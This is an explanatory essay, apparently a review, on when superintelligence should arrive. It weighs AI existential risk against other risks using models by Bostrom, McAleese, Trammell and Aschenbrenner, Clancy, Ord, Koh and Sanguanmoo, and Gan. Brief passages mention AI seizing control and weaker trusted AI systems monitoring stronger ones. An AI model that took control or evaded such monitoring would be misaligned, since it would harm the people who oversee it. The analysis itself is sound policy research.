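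However, whether to wait another year depends on how much each risk would change during that year, not on the totals for a century. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is less than 0.1% a year, while McAleese expected a year of alignment research to remove a full percentage point of AI risk. By his estimate, waiting would break even if the annual risk from everything other than AI were about 1%, and none of his figures comes near that. The dangers of new technologies will probably not be spread evenly, but even a badly timed one would not change the result. If a ten-year delay allowed engineered pandemics to arrive before superintelligence, it would add at most 3.3 percentage points of risk, while ten years of alignment research would remove ten. McAleese thought another year's delay might be worthwhile, but not a delay of hundreds of years.

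The downside of delaying AI also depends on what else slows down. Bostrom's imaginary lever slows biotechnology and weapons research along with AI, so pulling it postpones their dangers too, whereas delaying only AI leaves the other technologies on schedule. McAleese therefore preferred to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing synthetic biology and nanotechnology rather than speeding up AI. This would leave more time for alignment research, but he recognised that it would take a level of international coordination that may be hard to achieve.

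The break-even point is actually higher than 1%. If superintelligence would cause a catastrophe half the time, then half of the futures that a war or pandemic destroys during the wait would have ended badly anyway. The other risks would therefore have to reach about 2% a year to cancel the benefit of a year's wait that lowers the AI risk from 50% to 49%. As the AI risk approaches zero, the break-even point falls towards 1%. Bostrom gives a simpler rule in an endnote, which is to stop waiting when another year would reduce the AI risk by less than the annual risk from other sources, leaving discounting aside. This rule is accurate only when the AI risk is already small.

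### Changing the two weakest inputs

The two weakest numbers in McAleese's calculation are the speed at which AI risk falls and the size of the other risks.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, writing as elifland (2022) in *Forecasting thread*, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 60% if human-level AI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 55% if it arrived in the 2030s and 50% if it arrived between 2040 and 2060. Between the midpoints of the first and last periods, his estimate falls by a little over 0.4 percentage points a year, less than half of McAleese's rate. Lifland thought more time would help technical work a good deal in some scenarios but less in others, either because alignment would turn out to be fairly easy or because researchers would still have little time with powerful systems.

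These forecasts also don't measure what a deliberate delay would achieve. AI that arrives late because it is hard to build may then improve slowly, which would give people more time to react. Stopping research for ten years would not make AI harder to build. Computers might keep improving in the meantime, so that many more groups could build a superintelligence when work resumed. This is one reason McAleese did not consider slowing AI a reliably safe policy.

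When Bostrom claimed that state risk was low, he assumed technology would stay as it was in 2014. The years just before superintelligence may be more dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that AI could raise the yearly risk of engineered pandemics before anyone has a superintelligence able to prevent them. Great powers might also be especially likely to go to war in the run-up to superintelligence. Both dangers might pass once it existed, which is a reason to keep the period before it as short as possible.

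Two contributors to the note, Mia and Will, guessed the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over roughly the next century, assuming that neither AI nor a handful of people seized control. Mia put it at 97% if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 and 95% if this takes until 2045, while Will put it at 98.5% and 95.5%. The extra eighteen years add two or three percentage points of risk, or between 0.11 and 0.17 points a year. That yearly rate is around forty or fifty times McAleese's estimate of state risk, but well below his break-even point. The guesses also cover disasters that people would survive but that would make the long-term future worse.

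Waiting also risks a war that humanity survives but that leaves it less prepared for AI. McAleese thought a great-power war was unlikely to end humanity, but he expected it to make cooperation on AI much harder.

The table shows the total risk after a ten-year delay for several combinations of the two inputs. Building superintelligence immediately has a 50% risk, so delay is safer wherever the total in the table is below 50%.

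| Other existential risk per year | AI risk falls by 1 point a year | AI risk falls by 0.4 points a year | AI risk falls by 0.1 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 40.0% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 40.6% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.2% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 45.7% | 51.2% | 53.9% |
| 2% | 51.0% | 55.9% | 58.3% |

The top row uses McAleese's state risks alone, and the second adds roughly his estimate for other new technologies. The third is slightly above the higher of the two rates in the Forethought note. At McAleese's rate of progress, a decade's delay does harm only if the other risks exceed about 1.8% a year. The threshold is 0.8% at roughly Lifland's rate and 0.2% at a tenth of McAleese's. McAleese was therefore right that his conclusion about state risks would hold even with a tenfold error in his estimate of alignment progress, but with that error, the benefit of delay disappears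 if the other risks are as high as 0.2% a year.

Waiting might even make AI more dangerous. The Forethought note raises the possibility that current systems are unusually safe because training on human text gives them a deep understanding of human values. A later kind of AI may lack that understanding. According to the note, the risk of AI taking control is still probably lower on longer timelines. If it were higher, delay would be harmful no matter how small the other risks were.

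McAleese also assumed that AI risk falls in a straight line. He argued that progress would have a steady average rate even if it were uneven, but the decision to stop waiting depends on how much the next year would reduce the risk, not on the average. If alignment research instead halved the risk every 25 years, the first year would remove about 1.4 percentage points. After fifty years, with the risk at 12.5%, another year would remove only about a third of a point. If other risks come to 0.1% a year, waiting would add more risk than it removes after about 96 years, when the AI risk would still be 3.5%. A forum post titled *a simple model of agi deployment risk* also finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational, though its author calls any such estimate very speculative.

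His assumption that an aligned superintelligence would eliminate every other existential risk strengthens the case for haste. If it eliminated only half of them, an earlier arrival would avoid half as much risk, and the break-even levels in the table would roughly double.

All these calculations count only existential risk, and leave out the deaths during the wait that matter in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

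### The Great Filter

In *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Kenzi Amodei argued that the risks before superintelligence could be far larger than any of these figures. She starts from the fact that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have never seen a sign of another civilisation. Somewhere between the birth of a star and a civilisation that visibly spreads through space, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past, known as the Great Filter. The filter is no threat to us if it lies in the past, for instance because life hardly ever begins, but if it lies in the future, humanity will probably fail there too.

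One way of reasoning from our existence suggests that the filter lies ahead. If few civilisations die out before reaching our stage, many reach it, and an observer is more likely to be in a civilisation like ours. Amodei added that superintelligence is probably not the filter. An AI that killed its makers and spread across the galaxy would be as visible as the makers would have been, and nobody has seen one. So whatever stops civilisations probably does so before they build superintelligence. If known dangers such as biotechnology don't seem deadly enough, she concluded, people should worry more about dangers that nobody has thought of.

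If she is right, the case for delay fails. A constant danger would need a hazard rate of about 14% a year to stop all but one civilisation in a million within a century, far above the rate in the bottom row of the table.

One reply from members of the reading group was that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising space, so the silence doesn't rule out AI as the filter. Another was that the known risks, even combined, are much too small to account for the filter, which makes it more likely that the filter is behind us. Amodei's appeal to unknown dangers partly answers this, but it also means that no evidence about any particular danger could count against her view. A third was that if we might be living in a computer simulation, the empty sky is weaker evidence about what happens to real civilisations.

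The reasoning that puts the filter in the future is also open to dispute, because it depends on the self-indication assumption. This assumption holds that a person's own existence is evidence for theories in which more observers exist. Bostrom has argued against it, and others have defended it.

Even a filter in the future would not necessarily be a reason to hurry. It might be a step risk, such as an invention that nearly every civilisation makes and hardly any survives, and speed does not protect against step risks. Hurrying would help only if superintelligence could arrive before the fatal invention, and it would then be puzzling that almost no other civilisation had managed this. One member of the group instead proposed speeding up the development of self-replicating robots that can live in space. The member reasoned that a civilisation that built them would have got past the filter,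 since nobody has seen such robots. But this would guarantee only that something from human civilisation survived, possibly just the robots.

### When the transition takes years

Bostrom called superintelligence a step risk only on the condition that AI reaches that level quickly. If the rise takes twenty years instead of twenty hours, people spend those years alongside powerful AI systems that they may not fully control, with some chance of disaster each year. A slow transition is therefore partly a state risk, and prolonging it adds to that risk.

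A slow transition also gives people a chance to correct mistakes, so Bostrom thought a faster one would tend to be more dangerous. But he thought it would also make a singleton more likely, which might prevent wars afterwards. The Forethought note adds that the most promising safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and restrain stronger ones, which works less well when capabilities jump. With more time, institutions could also use human-level AI systems to work on safety before more powerful ones exist.

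Suppose a sudden transition carries a one-time step risk of 20%. A transition lasting twenty years with a hazard of 1% a year carries an exposure risk of 18%, plus its own step risk. To match the sudden transition's total risk, people would have to use the extra time to cut the step risk from 20% to about 2%. If the hazard were 0.5% a year, cutting the step risk to about 12% would be enough.

Postponing a transition can therefore add less risk than drawing it out. An extra year before the dangerous period begins adds only that year's background risk, so preparing then is safer than preparing halfway through, provided that people can learn what they need to before the powerful systems exist.

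## Economic models of speed and catastrophe

McAleese and Bostrom took the levels of other dangers in the world as given, but economists have built models in which those dangers depend on how advanced technology is, how fast it advances and how much a society spends on safety. Some of these models favour speed and others favour caution, largely because they differ in which processes stay at the same pace when technology accelerates.

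### Growing out of danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. In its first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Speeding up all technologies together shortens the time spent at each level without changing the hazard rate there, so the cumulative hazard falls.

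This holds even if the next level is more dangerous than the present one. Suppose a civilisation faces twenty years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, then twenty years at 0.5%, and then safety. Its chance of catastrophe is 11.3%. At double speed, each period lasts ten years and the chance falls to 5.8%. In year 15, only the faster civilisation is in the more dangerous period, so people living through the acceleration could easily think it had made them less safe.

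If no safe era ever comes, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration can't make it more likely, although it may make it happen sooner. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because the annual risk stays above zero. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a stagnant society has a 63% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes the paper to show that a pause "merely increases exposure time". The first model supports this only if a pause halts everything that affects risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)². Here A is the level of a dangerous technology, and the divisor represents policies and tools that improve with calendar time, regardless of A. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If A grows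 like (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

Their second model makes the safety effort respond to technology. A planner decides each year what share, x, of the consumption that technology makes possible people will actually enjoy. Society gives up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on risky products. The hazard rate is

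δ = c A^α x^β,

where c, α and β are positive constants. Technology on its own makes the world more dangerous, since α is positive, but β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant and devoted all further growth to safety would become safer. If β were not larger, only a collapse in consumption could prevent catastrophe.

A poor society does best to accept the danger, because extra consumption is worth a lot to it. As people get richer, another unit of consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some see in inequality and pollution.

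The planner doesn't have to care much about distant generations. The crucial parameter is γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar by about 65%. Survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise the hazard rate levels off or falls too slowly to avoid catastrophe, even under the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic estimates in support of a value above 1.

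In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year and the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. According to the paper's formula, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, so more than nine tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak. Because the rate of decline is proportional to growth, a lasting acceleration would reduce the danger far more than a single jump.

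The argument therefore depends on rich societies buying safety. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024), a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites some evidence that they do. Health receives a rising share of research spending, and the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But people buy medicine for themselves, whereas preventing extinction protects everybody, including people who pay nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this greatly understates the relevant effort because it leaves out regulation and measures against smaller disasters.

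*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop the hazard rate from falling, and uses formulas in which the rate always rises with consumption. An online *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad objects that consumption drove the risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 model makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers this criticism. The change does not answer the objection about coordination, because they still assume that policy is optimal. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also warn against reading it as a case for deregulation, because growth reduces risk in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

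### When inventing is the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then consider the danger of developing new technology, such as an experiment going wrong, rather than the danger from technology that already exists. They make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens. Doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the years needed for the same progress, so the total danger is unchanged. When ζ is greater than 1, doing experiments at the same time is more dangerous than doing them one after another, so speed raises the total. When ζ is less than 1, speed lowers it.

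Both kinds of danger can exist together. Suppose a stretch of technological progress takes ten years at normal speed. Existing technology adds a hazard of 0.1% a year at any speed, and inventing new technology adds 0.4% a year at normal speed. The table shows the cumulative hazard over the stretch, with safety policy held constant.

| Speed | Years | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
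| Half | 20 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Normal | 10 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Double | 5 | 3.3% | 4.5% | 8.5% |

In the last column, half speed is the safest. Going slower still would add more danger from existing technology than it would remove from inventing new technology. A revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), focuses on this risk-minimising speed and concludes that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". A society below that speed can become both richer and safer by going faster. But a positive safest speed can still favour slowing down, as it does in the example, where it is half the normal speed. The model alone cannot show whether the world is currently above or below the safest speed.

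An active safety policy strengthens the case for speed. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values of β and γ, this threshold rises from 1 to 5. Faster progress raises the yearly danger, which leads the planner to spend more on safety, and in this model the same spending protects against every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases. The model overstates the benefit of acceleration where protection must be provided separately, as with safety equipment that every laboratory needs. They also point out that if inventing were the only danger, stopping completely would be the safest course.

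### Faster science and small groups of attackers

Clancy uses estimates of the benefits and dangers of science to ask whether a philanthropist should pay to make scientific institutions work better. Faster science brings higher incomes and better health, but it might also bring forward the day when a small group can engineer a deadly virus. In his model, the yearly danger jumps to a higher level after that day.

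He estimates that, without the new dangers, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. Faster science would still do more good than harm if the new dangers raised the yearly death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points, as long as they could not end civilisation. At today's population, that is roughly 12 million extra deaths a year.

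Clancy estimates the size of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-range questions, and half were experts in the relevant fields. They debated and revised their answers but remained far apart. The median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period at 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The experts' medians were 8% and 10.25%. When Clancy converted the forecasts into yearly death rates, both groups' rates were well below his break-even point.

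The risk of extinction changes the answer. Clancy calculates that the experts put the yearly risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that science should not be sped up if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters' figures imply this only if the future is worth enormously more. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and the tournament could not create one. Anyone who takes the impersonal perspective will probably value the future at far more than a century of present welfare, so for them the case for faster science depends almost entirely on which group's estimate is closer to the truth.

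Clancy also considers whether better science could make each year safer even as it brings the dangerous years closer. This might happen if small groups always lag behind the scientific frontier. If they can do today what leading laboratories could do T years ago, and knowledge grows at a rate g per year, the laboratories have (1 + g)^T times as much knowledge as the small groups. With a twenty-year lag, by the time small groups can design a dangerous virus, the laboratories' knowledge has grown by 22% at 1% annual growth, or 49% at 2%, and they can use the additional knowledge to build vaccines and detectors.

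This advantage depends on the lag staying at twenty years while everything else speeds up. If growth doubles to 2% and the lag shrinks to ten years, the ratio returns to 1.22, because the small groups have accelerated as much as the frontier. If the lag shrinks to five years, the ratio is 1.10, and the defenders are worse off than they were with slow science.

AI may shorten the lag. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to biological weapons had been the difficulty of the research rather than access to materials. A system that explains specialist methods to beginners weakens that obstacle. Clancy mentions a 2023 experiment that used language models as tutors for this kind of work, though critics objected that it had not compared them with an ordinary search engine. He also notes that some laboratory skill is not written down anywhere, so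 it was unclear how much such a tutor could help. The experiment is old by AI standards, but his reasoning applies more strongly to better systems.

AI could also supply the defence against engineered viruses. In one of Clancy's scenarios, companies develop advanced AI on a schedule largely unaffected by grants to academic science. If that AI would have removed the threat, faster progress in biology does harm because it gives attackers their tools sooner without speeding up the defence.

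### If the end moves too

The benefits Clancy counts come from getting the results of science earlier. *On the value of advancing progress* (Ord 2024) argues that, from a long-term point of view, the value of such a gain depends on how human history ends. Ord's framework, which *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* sets out in more detail, plots the value of human life at each moment as a curve over time and takes the area under the curve as the value of the whole future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve one year earlier.

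Diagrams in Forethought's edition of the essay show two cases. In one, humanity ends on a fixed calendar date, so moving progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final quality, which may be much higher. In the other, moving progress forward also makes the end come sooner, for example because an invention inevitably destroys humanity soon after somebody makes it.

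Suppose humanity has fifty years left at a quality of 1 and then fifty at a quality of 5, for a total value of 300. If progress comes a year earlier and the date of humanity's end doesn't change, there are 49 years at 1 and 51 at 5, for a total of 304. If the end also comes a year earlier, there are 49 years at 1 and 50 at 5, and the total falls to 299 because the only change is the loss of one year at the present quality.

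An asteroid would end civilisation at a fixed date, while a doomsday invention would end it sooner if progress were faster. Ord thinks we know too little about which kind of end to expect, and that the case for general progress is weak until we know more. He proposes instead to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which is differential acceleration. His two cases are extremes, however. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, the end is a risk that recurs every year, with no fixed date or place in the sequence of inventions. A faster civilisation therefore gets further along the curve before a catastrophe happens, a gain that is missing from both of Ord's cases.

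### Time to learn and time to repair

The models so far assume that a technology's dangers, or at least their probabilities, are known. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that may turn out to be good or harmful. People can learn which it is by scaling it up or by letting time pass, since some side effects take years to appear. Scaling up is irreversible, so people who learn that way may discover that the technology is harmful when it is too late to scale it back.

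A small example shows why learning can justify a delay. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good. At full scale, it provides 10 units of value a year if it is good and does 20 units of harm a year if it is not. Its expected value is 8 − 4 = 4 units a year, or 40 over ten years, so going ahead is better than never using it. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is good, people would give up the first year but scale up only a good technology, and the expected value would be 0.8 × 9 × 10 = 72. Waiting is better because going ahead cannot be undone. If people could withdraw a harmful technology after the first year, starting at once would be better still, with an expected value of 4 + 72 = 76.

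If people can learn about the technology only by using it, they can start small. A one-year trial at a tenth of full scale, with proportional harms and benefits, has an expected value of 68.8, which is far better than going to full scale immediately. This value takes into account that a harmful technology would remain at a tenth of full scale permanently.

A company may choose differently because it does not bear all of the harm. If it bears only a tenth, it loses 2 units a year in the harmful case instead of 20. Going ahead immediately is then worth 76 to the company and waiting 72, so it goes ahead. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should deal with such a company when the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator isn't sure what the company knows or how much of the harm it bears.

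Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets the limit at the level to which it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The company may choose any level up to the limit, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers a better guaranteed outcome across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences their model allows. If the company goes slower than the limit because it has seen something worrying, society does at least as well as the regulator had planned.

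They also prove that, when the number of possible technology levels is finite, this is the only policy that both provides that guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. But both theorems concern the worst case, and a tax or a looser limit might do better on average if the regulator knew more about the company. The model also has only one company, so it cannot show what happens if a limit lets a less careful rival take the lead.

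Slowness also gives people time to reduce the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo include this effect by letting a harmful technology become a good one at some rate, as safety researchers find remedies and governments write rules. They assume that this rate does not rise with scale, because larger-scale harms are harder to repair. The best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, but the regulator now accounts for repair as well as learning when setting it.

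How long repair takes depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who wants to promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe from AI will stay below a ceiling and that AI will arrive no more than a year late. Its figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and without new safety knowledge the most capable AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job about 17 months. The permitted delay extends the time available to 30 months, so both promises can hold only if safety research is at least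 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

Gan finds that a company can come close to this minimum by doing safety research first and developing more capable systems later. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts development a year late, it can repeat the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In the scenario, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for both promises to be kept. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The policy works less well if early safety research is unproductive or does not carry over to later systems.

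### Counting only people alive today

In all of these models, a delay is a small loss compared with losing the whole future. In footnotes to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom describes most earlier work on timing as impersonal in this sense, including his own 2003 argument that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. The paper itself takes the person-affecting perspective.

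Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching increases expected lifespan if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where p is the risk of disaster, so it does for any risk below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed success of medicine. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to life.

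The choice is less stark if people can wait while researchers make AI safer. In the next model, the risk of disaster falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at about 2.5% a year. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The second column, derived from the same assumptions, shows the risk below which waiting is no longer worthwhile.

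| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch below | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
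| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The launch threshold is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards and r is the continuous rate at which the AI risk falls. The threshold doesn't depend on today's risk, which affects only how long it takes to reach it. Waits are short when progress is fast, because the risk soon falls far enough, and also when progress is slow, because waiting brings little benefit. The longest waits occur when the risk is very high and falls slowly.

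Under the same formula, the best time for superintelligence to arrive depends on a person's death rate. If the AI risk falls by 10% a year, somebody with ten years left to live does best if superintelligence arrives once the risk drops below about 48%. For somebody with sixty years left, the threshold is about 13%, so even people who care only about their own lifespan will disagree about timing.

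Switching between the two perspectives changes the result even more, because from the impersonal perspective m₀ becomes the background existential risk. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year and a successful superintelligence removes it. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the threshold drops from 19% to about 0.9%, and the best wait grows from 9.4 years to about 38. Bostrom's model gives a short wait mainly because ordinary death is about 25 times as common as existential catastrophe is in this example. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* concludes from the same difference that people who care mostly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Giving them better safety techniques may therefore lead them to launch sooner and may not always reduce existential risk.

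Bostrom then changes how people value the extra years. The next table shows his results for an initial risk of 50%. The second column repeats the basic model, and each later column adds one more assumption.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Every year counts equally | 3% yearly discount | Life also twice as good afterwards | Extra years also worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | Never launch | No wait | No wait |
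| 0.1% | No wait | 142.3 years | No wait | 1.9 years |
| 1% | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the 1,400 years lie too far ahead to count for much. If life after superintelligence is also much better, discounting can instead make them less cautious, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. The results hardly change when safety research is fast, but when it progresses at 1% a year, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years. The paper's advice is therefore least firm when safety progress is slow, which is when people would most want to know whether to keep waiting.

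For many settings, Bostrom concludes that it is best to move quickly until very capable AI exists and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. He adds that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people shortens the best waiting time further. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the analysis leaves out factors needed to choose the best timeline. The 97% figure is a break-even point for average lifespan and does not establish how much risk a company may impose on people who have not agreed to it.

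### What each model leaves at its old speed

In most of these models, some process keeps its old speed, and the conclusion depends largely on which one. The table covers the main cases.

| Model | What speeds up | What does not | Effect of more speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, danger from existing technology | All technology, and the wealth it brings | Yearly danger at each level of technology and safety effort | Less total risk |
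| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety tied to the calendar | Dangerous technology | Protective policies and tools | More total risk |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, danger from inventing, ζ = 1 and constant policy | Technology and its yearly danger | Nothing that affects risk | No change |
| Clancy | Academic science | AI development at companies | Depends on the extinction forecast |
| Small groups with a fixed lag | Frontier science | The lag in years | A larger lead for defenders |
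| Ord, fixed end | Progress | The date of the end | A more valuable future |
| Ord, moving end | Progress and the end | Nothing | One year of present life lost |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The scale of a technology | Learning and repair that take time | Less chance to avoid irreversible harm |
| Gan | AI capability | Growth of computing power and the time safety research takes | Less safety knowledge at each level of capability |
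| Bostrom | The arrival of superintelligence | Ageing, and progress on AI safety | Fewer deaths while waiting, but a riskier launch |

Speed helps people escape harmful processes that do not accelerate with it, such as ageing or the yearly chance of nuclear war, but leaves them less protected when safeguards such as safety research or the slow discovery of side effects fail to keep pace. Bostrom's timing model includes both kinds of process, so it gives an intermediate answer.

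Any of these rates can change. If smarter researchers discovered and repaired a technology's harms twice as fast, the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model could let companies scale it up twice as fast and still know as much at each level of scale.

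## Would smarter humans make AI safer?

Smarter researchers might make a technology safe sooner, but they would probably also develop it sooner. Bostrom weighed these effects for superintelligence and tentatively concluded that cognitive enhancement is desirable, at least with respect to the dangers of an intelligence explosion. He thought that having less time to prepare would do little harm if people were thinking faster, and that better thinking would help research on controlling AI more than research on building it.

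### Fewer years, same progress

Bostrom doubted that people would learn much about surviving an intelligence explosion from extra years of history, because nobody can rehearse one. He thought the outcome would depend on how much progress they had made on the control problem when it began, and on how much skill and intelligence they had to apply the best solutions and improvise the rest.

If the explosion comes sooner only because everyone is thinking faster, there is less time for that work, but no less of it gets done. In the earlier numerical example of this, both speeds double and the risk stays at 37%.

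People would also be smarter when the critical moment came. Suppose this let them get 20% more protection from the same preparedness, so that 40 units protected them as well as 48 would have otherwise. The risk would fall from 37% to 30%, even if alignment research had sped up no more than capabilities research. If capability grew twice as fast, preparedness would have to grow only 1.67 times as fast to keep the risk at 37%.

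In an endnote, Bostrom adds that trust between countries in the run-up to an intelligence explosion may matter. Greater intelligence wouldn't obviously increase trust, since a cleverer rival may be better at deception.

### Lessons that take generations

Thinking faster doesn't solve some problems sooner. Bostrom imagines that people can foresee a weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Humanity would want as long as possible to learn to avoid war before anyone invented the weapon. Countries might learn gradually, as the members of the European Union did after centuries of fighting each other, or small nuclear wars might shock them into building institutions that prevent larger ones. If greater intelligence did little to speed up this learning, enhancement would only make the weapon arrive sooner.

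Suppose great wars now break out at a rate of two a century, and the rate halves every fifty years as countries learn to get along. If the weapon arrives in fifty years, humanity can expect about 0.7 wars after that date, and the total risk of catastrophe is 7%. If smarter engineers build it in 25 years but countries learn no faster, the expected number of wars rises to about one and the risk to nearly 10%. But if enhancement also doubled the speed at which countries learned, the risk would fall to 3.5%. The argument against enhancement in this example therefore depends on the assumption that it would do little to help countries learn faster.

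Bostrom extends his conclusion to other dangers that call for foresight and abstract reasoning, and contrasts them with challenges that people meet by adapting to experience or building institutions over several generations. Superintelligence may pose both kinds of problem. Working out how to control a machine takes insight, but persuading rival governments and companies to hold back until this is solved may, like learning to keep the peace, depend more on experience and institutions. His argument is therefore strongest if the main obstacle to safe AI is technical.

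### The effect on exceptional ability

Bostrom expected enhancement to lead to more progress on the control problem before the intelligence explosion, partly because he thought solving it depended more on extreme intellectual ability than building AI did. An average researcher with plenty of time can run another experiment, but may never have the idea that solves a hard theoretical problem.

A modest rise in average ability disproportionately increases the number of exceptional people. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score above 130 and 0.13% above 145. The table shows how much more common these scores would become if everyone's score rose by the same amount. The three increases are the gains Bostrom gives for choosing the best of 2, 10 and 100 embryos.

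| Rise in everyone's IQ | People above 130 | People above 145 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 points | 1.9 times as many | 2.4 times as many |
| 11.5 points | 4.8 times as many | 9.5 times as many |
| 18.8 points | 10 times as many | 30 times as many |

If building AI takes an IQ of 130 and useful work on control takes 145, enhancement increases the supply of control researchers faster. If the requirements are reversed, enhancement favours capabilities research. Bostrom gives reasons to think that control is the harder intellectual task, but no measurements. Test scores are also at best a rough guide to who will have original ideas.

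Some ideas may also be beyond everyone alive, however long they work. HotAir's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* raises this possibility for existential risks in general. Humanity might be in danger now and unable to recognise it, because the relevant theory depends on a concept that human brains can't grasp. Extra time wouldn't help against such a danger, but enhancement might.

Bostrom's other reason for optimism was that more capable people and societies would be more likely to see why the control problem matters. In an endnote, he wrote that the people who took the problem seriously in 2014 seemed to come disproportionately from the top of the ability range, though he acknowledged there could be other explanations. He also expected mediocrities and cranks to flood the field if it became fashionable.

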